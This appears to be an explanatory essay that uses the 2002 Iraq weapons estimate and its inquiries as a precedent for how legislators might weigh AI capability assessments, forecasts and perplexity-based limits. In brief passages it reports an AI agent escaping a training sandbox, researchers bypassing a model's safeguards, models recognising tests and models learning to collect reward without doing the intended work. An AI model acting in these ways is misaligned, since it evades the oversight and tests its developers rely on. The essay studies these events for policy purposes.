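# The 2002 Iraq weapons estimate as a precedent for legislators acting on contested AI capability forecasts

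## The 2002 estimate, the votes that followed and the inquiries

In October 2002 the United States Congress authorised President George W. Bush to go to war with Iraq. A few days earlier the American intelligence agencies had finished a classified paper of about ninety pages on Iraqi weapons, which senators had asked to see before they voted. The agencies wrote that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. American and British forces invaded in March 2003. Search teams then found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme, and over the next thirteen years official inquiries in Washington and London re-examined the intelligence and how governments had used it.

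Legislators who deal with AI are in a comparable position. They may have to decide whether a company can release or export a system, based on a capability assessment (a judgement of what a weapons programme or an AI system can do now) or a capability forecast (a judgement of what AI systems will be able to do by a given date). They can rarely test either themselves. The Iraq estimate is an unusually well documented case of a legislature acting on an assessment that turned out to be wrong, because the inquiries published so many of the records.

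### How an estimate gets written

A National Intelligence Estimate is the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint written judgement on a question of national security. Most of the many other papers they produce come from a single agency, and some give the view of a single analyst whose manager never looked at the raw reports. An estimate requires every agency to agree to the text or record its disagreement.

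In its 2004 *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq*, usually called the Senate report, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence describes how an estimate is produced. The executive branch, Congress or a military commander requests it, and terms of reference then set the questions it will cover. A National Intelligence Officer, a senior specialist at the council that manages these papers, takes charge of the draft. Experts from each agency comment on the draft and then meet to debate it. An agency whose view is not adopted may write a dissenting footnote. The draft normally then goes to other intelligence officials and a panel of outside experts for review, and finally to a board of the agencies' chiefs, who tend to approve it on the day they see it.

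In 2002 George Tenet chaired that board as Director of Central Intelligence, a post that put him in charge of both the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the agencies as a group. The estimate formally belonged to the director. Sherman Kent, who ran the process from 1952 to 1967, wrote that the other chiefs could try to persuade the director but "could not outvote him"; they could concur or dissent in a footnote.

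A finished estimate opens with its key judgments, a summary that is often the only part people read. An estimate typically takes three to six months, although the drafting guidelines allow a fast track of two to three weeks. The fastest was probably written during the Suez crisis of 1956, when officials drafted an estimate of Soviet intentions in about half an hour and cleared it within a few hours.

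British intelligence papers have no dissenting footnotes. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, issues agreed intelligence assessments to ministers. About thirty officials on loan from other departments draft its papers, groups of experts debate the drafts, and the committee settles the text at its weekly meeting. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), known as the Butler review after its chairman, explains how this differs from American practice. A JIC paper takes a single position. When the evidence is unclear, the committee may set out alternative readings, but all its members must accept each one as viable, and the paper does not identify which members favoured which reading.

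A senator with the full American estimate could see that the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the central nuclear judgement, but a British minister reading a JIC paper had no comparable sign of dissent. The JIC also includes officials from policy departments such as the Foreign Office and the Treasury alongside the intelligence chiefs, while the American board is made up of the organisations that collect and analyse intelligence.

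### From the senators' letters to the invasion

No one in the administration had asked for an estimate on Iraq's weapons. *"Fantasy" clashes with reality over Iraq policy* (Salon, 2004) draws on a book by Senator Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee at the time, to describe a closed meeting with Tenet on 5 September 2002. Graham and two colleagues, Carl Levin and Richard Durbin, assumed that an estimate already existed and asked to see it. The officials answered with "blank stares". The agencies had last written a full joint assessment of Iraq's weapons in December 2000, and had never devoted a National Intelligence Estimate to them.

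Four senators then wrote letters, which the committee later reproduced in the Senate report's chapter *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*. On 9 September, Durbin asked Tenet for a joint document and a public, unclassified summary. Graham's letter the next day covered weapons as well as the readiness of the Iraqi army, the effect of an American attack on the region and Saddam Hussein's likely response. On 13 September, Dianne Feinstein asked Bush for help in getting an estimate of the "nature, magnitude and immediacy" of the threat, which she called vital to any resolution that might come before the Senate. Levin's letter of 17 September had the longest list of questions. At a committee hearing that day, Senator Richard Lugar remarked that the president had no estimate either, and Tenet replied that he saw the president six mornings a week.

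Tenet had already ordered the estimate by the morning of 12 September, and the officers in charge first copied language from existing papers. They sent out a draft on 23 September, held one day-long meeting with the agencies' analysts on the 25th and circulated a second draft on the 26th. They skipped the outside review. The board approved the estimate on 1 October, about three weeks after the first letter, and the agencies printed it that day. Several of the analysts later said the fast pace had made the text worse.

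On 24 September, the British government published the September dossier, a paper on Iraqi weapons with a foreword by Prime Minister Tony Blair. Ministers emphasised that it had the backing of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which had never before produced a document for the public. The CIA released an American counterpart, the unclassified White Paper, on 4 October. US intelligence agencies had adapted its key judgments from those of the classified estimate.

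The House of Representatives passed the resolution on 10 October by 296 to 133, with 215 Republicans and 81 Democrats in favour, according to the official tally, *Final Vote Results for Roll Call 455* (2002). The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*, a comparison of the law with rival proposals, records that the Senate adopted the House's text without amendment in the early hours of 11 October and that Bush signed it on 16 October. The Senate vote was 77 to 23. *Congress Backs War on Iraq*, in the Los Angeles Times, counted 48 Republicans and 29 Democrats in favour, with 21 Democrats, one Republican and one independent against. All of the four letter-writers except Feinstein voted no. Graham attacked the resolution in debate as "too timid" because he wanted Congress to give the president wider powers against international terrorists, so the three no votes should not be read simply as verdicts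 on the estimate.

New evidence arrived during the five months between the American vote and the war. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the Security Council. *Senate Panel Blasts Pre-War Intelligence* (Kerr, 2004) notes that, about two weeks before the invasion, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The American agencies mostly kept their judgements, and Butler's committee was surprised that nobody in London re-examined the intelligence as the inspectors kept finding little. The House of Commons approved military action on 18 March by 412 votes to 149, and the invasion began on 20 March.

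From June 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team of weapons specialists, visited suspect sites, read captured documents and questioned Iraqi scientists and officials. Its main report appeared on 30 September 2004, nearly two years after Congress voted.

### What the agencies claimed, and how the claims held up

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence examined the estimate twice. In 2004 it assessed whether the intelligence that the agencies held supported what they had written. In *Postwar Findings About Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006), it compared the estimate with the Iraq Survey Group's findings to assess whether the agencies had been right. The committee had good reason to keep these questions separate, because a conclusion can be wrong despite careful work or right by chance despite careless work.

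The agencies wrote that Iraq "is reconstituting its nuclear weapons program". They did not believe that it had a bomb yet, but they forecast that, if left unchecked, it would probably have one by the end of the decade. Their evidence was mainly Iraq's purchases of high-strength aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges, and of magnets, balancing machines and machine tools. The agencies also thought that Iraq was bringing its nuclear scientists back together, and they cited activity at several suspect sites.

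In 2004 the committee judged the claim unsupported. All of the equipment was dual-use, meaning that it had ordinary industrial or conventional military applications as well as nuclear ones, and no report showed that Iraq was buying it for a suspect nuclear facility. The scientists had indeed kept working at their old institutions, but there was no evidence that anyone had recently regrouped them. The agencies had also said that Iraq was "vigorously trying to procure uranium ore and yellowcake" in Africa, which the committee found overstated. After the war the Survey Group concluded that Iraq's ability to restart a nuclear programme had been decaying since 1991. It also recovered an Iraqi intelligence document recording that Iraq had turned down an offer of Congolese uranium.

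The key judgments stated flatly that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons." The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that this overstated both what the agencies knew and what their own analysts thought. The evidence did show that Iraq had the technical ability to make such weapons, was trying to buy dual-use materials, and had never properly accounted for the stocks it held before the 1991 Gulf War. An analyst could reasonably infer from this that Iraq might have kept some of the old stock, but no one could justify stating as fact that it had such weapons.

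The more detailed claims were also poorly supported. The agencies put the chemical stockpile at up to 500 metric tons, much of it added in the previous year. They wrote that every main part of the biological programme was active and that most parts were larger and more advanced than before 1991. The committee found that Iraq had renovated old facilities and done research that could have served a weapons programme, but that few reports linked the work to one. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological factories came largely from one informant, to whom American intelligence never had direct access.

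After the war the Survey Group found no chemical stockpile and no sign of new production. Coalition forces did find about 500 chemical munitions, some filled and some empty, but all were degraded and apparently made before 1991. The Survey Group also found no direct evidence that Iraq had biological weapons or bulk agent after 1996.

The agencies also wrote that Iraq was developing a drone "probably intended to deliver biological warfare agents". Iraq was building small drones, but none of the reports the committee saw described a plan to use them for chemical or biological attack, and most of the analysts thought their main purpose was conventional. An Air Force footnote, which treated biological delivery as possible but unlikely, was closer to the evidence.

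In a second claim about drones, the agencies wrote that an Iraqi purchasing agent's attempt to buy mapping software that worked only for the United States "strongly suggests" an interest in targets there. The CIA already had information that the agent might not have understood what the software covered. The committee found the claim unsupported, and a CIA review after the war attributed the attempted purchase to "carelessness or greed". The Survey Group concluded that Iraq had meant its drones for reconnaissance and electronic warfare.

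Missiles are the exception. The agencies had judged that Iraq was building missiles that could fly further than the 150 kilometres the United Nations allowed, was working towards medium-range missiles, and had hidden "up to a few dozen" variants of the Soviet Scud. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found all of these judgements reasonable on the intelligence available. On the Scuds, the agencies had acknowledged in the body of the estimate that they had no direct evidence and were reasoning from gaps in Iraq's accounts to the United Nations. Flight-test data recovered after the war confirmed that the missiles broke the range limit, but Iraq had no hidden Scuds. It had destroyed its remaining Scuds in 1991, and the Survey Group obtained a document that accounted, by serial number, for all 819 that Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union.

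The Scud judgement therefore passed the 2004 test, because the intelligence supported it, but failed the 2006 test, because it turned out to be false. The committee concluded that most of the major key judgments either overstated the intelligence or lacked support in it. Better analysis would have removed or softened most of the claims on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on drones, but it would probably have left the Scuds in. Insisting that an assessment match its evidence protects a legislator against overstated or unsupported claims, but not against a supported claim that turns out to be false.

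### What each inquiry could and could not examine

The committee began its formal review in June 2003. Its staff read tens of thousands of pages and interviewed more than 200 people. To judge the analysts on what they had known before the war, the staff tried to ignore the discoveries in Iraq until they had finished with the prewar material. The first report was to cover the quantity and quality of the intelligence, whether the judgements were reasonable and independent, how the agencies passed them to the executive and Congress, and whether anyone had pressed analysts to change them. The committee found no evidence that political pressure had caused the errors, a finding that three Democratic members disputed. It put off assessing the accuracy of the intelligence until the Survey Group had finished.

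In February 2004 the members also agreed to leave the question of whether officials' public statements had matched the intelligence to a second phase. The White House refused to hand over the Presidential Daily Briefs, the short intelligence papers that the president receives each morning. As a result, the Senate report released on 9 July 2004, four months before a presidential election, covered the agencies and contained very little about the administration.

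The second phase took four years. The comparison with postwar findings appeared in September 2006, together with a study of information supplied by the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. A May 2007 report covered the agencies' prewar predictions about conditions in Iraq after an invasion. In June 2008 the committee finally reported on the public statements. It found that what senior officials had said about Iraqi weapons mostly matched the agencies' assessments, though the officials had often left out the disagreements among the agencies. It also found that the assessments did not support the officials' suggestions of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaida.

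Bush had set up a separate commission in February 2004, under the former senator Charles Robb and the judge Laurence Silberman, to examine what the intelligence agencies knew about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq and elsewhere. It reported on 31 March 2005. This commission did see the daily briefs on Iraqi weapons, and found them "more alarmist, and less nuanced" than the estimate. The president had not authorised it to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence they received. None of the American inquiries was asked to examine what members of Congress did with the estimate. The Senate committee came nearest when it asked whether the judgements had reached Congress properly, but that question concerned the agencies' conduct.

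Butler's committee of five had a broader brief and much less time. The British government announced it on 3 February 2004 and wanted a report before the summer recess. The committee was to examine intelligence on weapons programmes in all countries of concern and on the trade that supplied them, the accuracy of the intelligence on Iraq up to March 2003, and any gap between what the agencies had gathered and what the government had made of it. Unlike the senators that July, Butler could therefore assess the accuracy of the intelligence, although he had only interim reports and briefings from the Survey Group. The members chose not to comment on the American agencies, and their terms of reference did not cover whether the war had been right.

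Butler's Committee of Privy Counsellors reported on 14 July 2004. It found no evidence of deliberate distortion and judged that JIC papers had in general reflected the raw intelligence correctly. However, checks after the war had thrown doubt on a high proportion of the human sources. When officials turned JIC papers into the September dossier, they also lost the warnings about how thin some of the evidence was. The committee thought it a mistake to publish the dossier in the JIC's name and with its authority, because "more weight was placed on the intelligence than it could bear". Blair conceded in the Commons that the evidence had been "less certain, less well-founded than was stated at the time", according to Stinson (2004), in *"Serious Flaws" Found in British Dossier*. Opposition members complained that the committee had blamed no individual.

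The Iraq Inquiry later examined the decision to go to war itself. Prime Minister Gordon Brown set it up in 2009 under Sir John Chilcot, who had been one of the five members of Butler's committee. It covered the period from the summer of 2001 to July 2009, including the run-up to the war, the fighting and the occupation. Chilcot reported in July 2016 that the government had presented its judgements about the threat from Iraqi weapons with a certainty that was not justified. He gave no opinion on whether the war was legal, which he regarded as a matter for a court.

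## Setting the question an AI capability assessment must answer

Butler's Committee of Privy Counsellors prefaced its report with a glossary that distinguishes between a programme, a capability and weapons. A country has a programme when it assigns people and resources, under management, to research on weapons of mass destruction or to making munitions. It has a capability when it has the knowledge, production facilities and raw materials to make a chemical or biological agent, or a nuclear device, and turn it into a weapon. Weapons are munitions together with their delivery systems, so a tank of nerve agent is not a weapon. According to the glossary, a country with a capability could produce munitions if required, but this "does not mean that they have been produced".

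The American papers of October 2002 did not clearly separate having a weapons programme, being able to make weapons and possessing them. The classified estimate was titled *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* and the White Paper *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (National Security Archive, 2004). Both titles refer to programmes, but the key judgments stated that Iraq had the weapons, although the evidence showed mainly that it could make them. On 7 October, three days before the House voted, President Bush said in Cincinnati that Iraq "possesses and produces" chemical and biological weapons.

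The resolution that Congress passed also shifts from weapons capability to actual weapons. In one clause, Congress accuses Iraq of "continuing to possess and develop a significant chemical and biological weapons capability". In another, it cites Iraq's "capability and willingness" to use such weapons, then the risk that it would "employ those weapons" against the United States. Under Butler's definitions, the first charge could be true of a country without any filled shells, while the second makes sense only if the shells exist. A member could therefore vote for the text believing either that Iraq had weapons or that it had only the capability.

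Whether Iraq had a stockpile or only the means to make one mattered for the decision, because a government might use an existing stockpile, or pass it to terrorists, within days. If it has only the means to make one, inspectors have more time to work and other governments have more time to watch the factories. The two claims also need different evidence. An inventory of equipment and trained staff can support the claim that a government could make weapons, but the claim that it has them needs something closer to a sample, a production record or a witness whose account someone has checked. The nuclear judgement was more complicated because it combined a claim about a programme under way with a forecast of a bomb by the end of the decade.

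### Five questions about an AI system

People who call an AI model dangerous may mean that it can do something harmful, that its protections against misuse are weak, or that it behaves badly when nobody has told it to. They may also be thinking of a later model or one that a rival is building, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Evaluators find out what a model can do by giving it tasks and scoring the results. This is easier than assessing Iraq was, because the model exists and its developer can hand it over. But models outgrow the tests. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a benchmark, or standard test, on which AI systems reproduced results about 20% of the time in 2024 and almost every time fifteen months later. METR, an independent organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, found that an earlier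 Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, could complete tasks "at least" 16 hours long. That was close to the most METR could measure without writing new tasks. Legislators should read a score at the top of the scale as a minimum. Anthropic also points out that public benchmarks cannot measure how much AI is speeding up AI development, which requires records from inside the companies.

A second question is how well a model's protections work, meaning the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. People test these protections by trying to get around them. One success proves a weakness, but many failed attempts do not rule one out. Two models with the same ability may call for different decisions if their protections differ. The US government's export order of June 2026 against two Anthropic models followed a report that researchers had bypassed the protections on the models'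 hacking skills, so a claim about protections as well as ability prompted the order.

How a model tends to behave is a separate question from what it can do. A model may be able to deceive its users but rarely do so, or it may cause harm through a habit that takes little skill. Evaluators can observe its behavior in staged situations, but evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) makes the results harder to trust. Records of real work are a useful check. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped a sandbox, an isolated environment for training. The escape showed both that the agent could get out and that it would. Senator Graham made a similar distinction in 2002 when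 he asked for assessments of both Saddam Hussein's weapons and his likely response to an attack.

No test can settle what models will do by a given date, so forecasters extend past trends. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, calls an extension of its own trend line a "naive forecast". Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, so a forecaster who had extended the earlier trend would have guessed too low. A forecast date also means little without a probability. Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* found that some of the company's statements implied odds above 50%, while others left the odds unclear.

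Judging how far a rival has got is most like judging Iraq's weapons programs, because the assessor usually cannot examine what is being assessed. Open-weight models are an exception, since their developers publish the trained network for anyone to download and test. For a rival's unreleased models, officials have to reason from the company's own statements, its chip purchases and whatever intelligence agencies can collect. Even companies in the same country know little about each other. Pachocki (2026) published measurements of OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood.

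### Which decisions depend on which question

On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the order as setting up a voluntary arrangement between industry and government on the release of the most capable models. The government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before its release to test what it can do and whether its protections hold. Officials would learn little about a rival's progress from testing one company's model, and the order creates no licence that they could refuse.

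Officials can still influence a release. On 26 June a developer that had shown the government its new models released them first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had taken the firmer step of using export controls against Anthropic. A legislator who reads that the framework is voluntary should therefore ask what other powers officials could use after seeing a test result.

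Six companies made broader promises on 29 September in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia, and explains that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. The voluntary commitments include independent audits and protections against unintended access to computer systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), and Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. An audit could cover ability, protections or behaviour, so a legislator would do well to find out which of these the auditors examined before relying on it.

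The chip rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 depends on a judgement about rivals. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it targets the remote use of advanced chips. Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power from data centres abroad without importing the chips. The rule now requires licences where a data centre supplies them with a significant amount. Whether this is wise depends on how far Chinese developers have got, how much they rely on rented chips and what they would do without them, which no test of an American model could show.

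Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it has not become law. The magazine Reason reports that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and also systems with certain "precursor" traits. Evaluators can test whether a system has one of these traits, since that depends on its present ability, or perhaps its behaviour. But calling the trait a precursor also forecasts that it will lead to superintelligence. The aluminium tubes in the 2002 estimate likewise combined an observable fact with a judgement about what it meant. Iraq really was buying the tubes, but most of the agencies were wrong about what they were for. Members who debate the bill will need evidence that each trait does lead to superintelligence, as well as a way of detecting it.

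European and state laws have mostly started from the amount of computation used to train a model, because it is easier to measure than ability. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 calculations (ten trillion trillion), but the developer can contest this. Developers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025.

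California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, sets its cutoff ten times higher, at 10^26 calculations. It requires the largest developers to publish how they judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold (a stated level of ability at which extra measures apply) that could pose a catastrophic risk. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. In both the European and the Californian law, the count of calculations determines who must carry out an assessment but cannot replace the assessment itself.

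Judging a model by the number of calculations used to train it assumes that bigger training runs produce more capable models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that much of the world's AI regulation relied on this assumption just as companies were finding other ways to improve their models, such as letting them reason for longer before answering. He was right about those other ways, but he also cited growing evidence that bigger training runs "may be hitting a wall", and OpenAI's figures for 2026 show that they did not.

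### Perplexity as a yardstick

Those figures appeared on 22 November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies compare their models by perplexity. Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders suggested using perplexity to limit how capable AI may become. Anthropic replied on 4 December.

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict the next token, meaning a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen before. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example of the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The evaluator repeats this for every token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages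 the results:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens. Researchers also call this average the pretraining loss, or cross-entropy loss. Perplexity is e raised to that power, and lower values of both are better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing each time between two equally likely tokens.

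OpenAI's GPT-3.5, released in 2022, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These figures imply that the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

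The recent part of the curve is the steepest. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line to the 13 models whose scores OpenAI had published, leaving out one that is still internal. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The test text came from OpenAI's own computer code. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, suspects that the bend may be an artefact of the measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, but notes that OpenAI admits the body of test text is small.

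Pachocki thinks a model's intelligence comes mainly from pretraining and that the many later techniques mostly harness it, so anyone who wants to understand the pace of AI should track pretraining. He proposed that developers adopt common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that limits on how capable AI may be relative to people can loosen as safety methods improve, and that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". They also said shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind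 careless ones. As Constantin observes, they did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to companies that broke the rules.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the disclosure, published Anthropic's own curve and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that pretraining loss is an excellent research tool, since it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objected to basing a limit on it. After pretraining, developers apply reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The model learns to solve scientific problems, write code and act as an assistant this way, and perplexity does not measure any of this learning.

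OpenAI's models illustrate the problem. The scores below are from Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. 极客慢生活 (2026) relays them in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, a Chinese commentary on Kaplan's article.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

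The top three models have almost identical perplexity but span 22 points in capability. A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. Across three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, scores similarly rose from 130 to 140 while the loss hardly changed. Don't Worry About the Vase adds that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on the measure, though they came out almost three years apart.

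Kaplan also considered how companies would respond to a limit. He expected developers to rely more heavily on reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that this method brings its own alignment problems, because a model may learn to collect the reward without doing what its developers wanted. Developers could also spend the waiting time on better training methods and pull ahead quickly once the limit rose.

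In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) show that a company could easily cheat a perplexity limit. It could train a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give any token containing that letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. An auditor would spot this trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. A company that divides text into tokens differently will also get a different score, even if it isn't trying to cheat. They still support a limit, provided that a reasonable third party applies it, because it would slow development anyway and regulators could amend it. They think a shared test text would remove much of the difficulty of comparing companies.

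Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much progress a limit on perplexity would not cover. It compares open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity but different release dates. Their capability still rose about half as fast as that of the best open-weight models (range 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies' closed models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

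On this evidence Kaplan is right that perplexity should not be the only limit, but Pachocki did not propose making it the only one. His post mentioned "other measurements" and listed advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of the idea, so the two companies disagree less than the headlines suggest. They still disagree about how much weight perplexity should carry. It would not have reflected most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and 2025, when the gains came after pretraining, but it did reflect the acceleration of 2026.

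In Butler's terms, perplexity is closer to an inventory of materials and equipment than to a finding about weapons. A legislator can learn something from it about what developers could build from a pretrained model, but not what the finished model can do, whether its protections hold or how it behaves. The number also doesn't correspond to a fixed level of danger, since nobody had worked out in advance which abilities would appear at 0.76. A legislator who hears that a model is below some limit should ask for test results on the ability that prompted the concern.

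### How long an assessment needs

In Conclusion 89, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence held that haste had not caused the fundamental flaws in the 2002 estimate, which the agencies wrote in three weeks. Several of the analysts complained of the pace, and the committee accepted that extra time might have let them correct minor inaccuracies. In Conclusion 88, it faulted the agencies for not starting sooner, saying they should have seen that Iraq warranted an estimate before senators asked for one.

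The way the officers drafted the estimate supports Conclusion 89. They started from existing papers, so some of the weak judgements had been written before the deadline was set. Another month would have helped only if someone had used it to go back to the raw reports. The schedule still did harm, because outside review was skipped and debate was limited to a single day, and someone might have challenged the old language at either stage. It is hard to say whether an outside panel would have caught the main errors, since its members would have been reading the same draft.

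The executive order's maximum of 30 days is longer than the nineteen days between Tenet's order for the estimate and its approval, but a company may offer less. Whether a month is enough depends on what officials want to know and what they have prepared. Officials who already have suitable tests can learn a good deal about a model's abilities in that time, but if the model passes them all, they will need harder ones, which take time to write. Attempts to break a model's protections can continue indefinitely, so a report on them should state how many people tried, for how long and with what access.

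A window before release helps much less with the other questions. Officials cannot work out in 30 days how far a Chinese developer has progressed if nobody has been following the company, and a forecast needs a record of earlier measurements. This work has to begin before there is a model to approve or a bill to vote on, which is the point of Conclusion 88. The committee directed that criticism at the agencies, but its own members were also late, first asking for an estimate five weeks before the House voted.

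## Checking the evidence beneath the judgement

Once legislators know which question an assessment answers, they can ask what evidence it was based on. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that most of what American analysts knew about Iraq's weapons in September 2002 dated from before the 1991 Gulf War. For the years after the war, the analysts relied mainly on inspectors' reports until 1998, and then on satellite images, reports of purchases and accounts from people who had left Iraq.

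### The loss of the inspectors in 1998

United Nations inspectors worked in Iraq from 1991 until December 1998, and American and British agencies depended heavily on their findings. In 1995 the inspectors confronted Iraqi officials with evidence that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium in 1988 than its civilian laboratories could use. That August, Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the minister in charge of military industry, defected. Iraq then admitted that it had made biological weapons before the Gulf War. The *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the report by Robb and Silberman's WMD Commission, says Iraq had produced about 30,000 litres of biological agent, while the American agencies had thought it might have up to 1,000.

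The American agencies had nobody ready to replace the inspectors, and after 1998 they had no human source inside Iraq reporting on its weapons programmes. Senate staff asked why the CIA had not sent in an officer, and an official replied that it "takes a rare officer" to survive that kind of scrutiny for long. The senators found no evidence that a lack of money had held the agencies back, and blamed a culture that avoided risk.

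The evidence that remained was indirect. Satellite photographs could show building work at a vaccine plant but not what was in the fermenters. Analysts should have become less sure as their information got worse. Instead, they expected Iraq to take advantage of the inspectors' absence and looked for signs that it was. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called this presumption "a hypothesis in search of evidence".

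### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

In early 2000 American intelligence began to receive reports from an Iraqi chemical engineer, known to the Americans as Curveball, who had fled abroad. He described seven biological weapons factories, mounted on trucks and rail cars to hide them from inspectors, and said one had started production as early as 1997. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, Germany's intelligence service controlled him and passed what he said to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's spy agency. By September 2001 the DIA had sent almost 100 of his reports to the other intelligence agencies.

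The Germans refused to let American officers question him, saying that he would not talk to Americans and spoke no English. But he gave his answers in a mixture of English and Arabic. Interpreters translated them into a European language, and DIA officers translated them back into English, which led to some misunderstandings.

Intelligence services are supposed to validate a source by checking whether he has the access he claims, what his motives are and whether someone else controls him. The DIA's officers never tried to validate this source. They told investigators that they had been a "conduit" and that analysts should decide whether to believe the reports. The analysts could only check whether his story was consistent, technically possible and in agreement with other information. It passed those tests, but a well-informed invention would have passed them too.

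Curveball's reports changed the agencies' judgement. In the late 1990s they had written that Iraq could have biological weapons. In December 2000 they still could not confirm that it had made any, and they attributed the claim of large-scale production to "a single source". In the 2002 estimate they stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. A State Department analyst told the Senate committee that without Curveball one "could only honestly say" that Iraq had a motive for building mobile factories and was trying to buy components for them.

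Readers of the estimate could not have known how much depended on him, because it attributed the mobile factories to "multiple" sources. Three other people had mentioned mobile facilities, but each had supplied only one report, and none proved reliable. One was an asylum seeker who contradicted his own account in October 2003. Another had links to an exile group, the Iraqi National Congress, and had spoken only of research laboratories, not factories. The DIA issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but it did not recall his report. Analysts were using the report again by July, and it went into the estimate that October.

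There were also warnings about Curveball himself, as the WMD Commission found:

- In May 2000 a Defense Department specialist on loan to the CIA met him, the only American official to do so before the war. Curveball had described an accident that killed several co-workers, and the specialist wanted to find out whether he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. The result was inconclusive. The specialist noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and appeared to have a bad hangover.
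- In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the path that he said the trucks used. Analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them.
- In April 2002 a foreign service that also received his reports told the CIA that it believed much of what he said, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.
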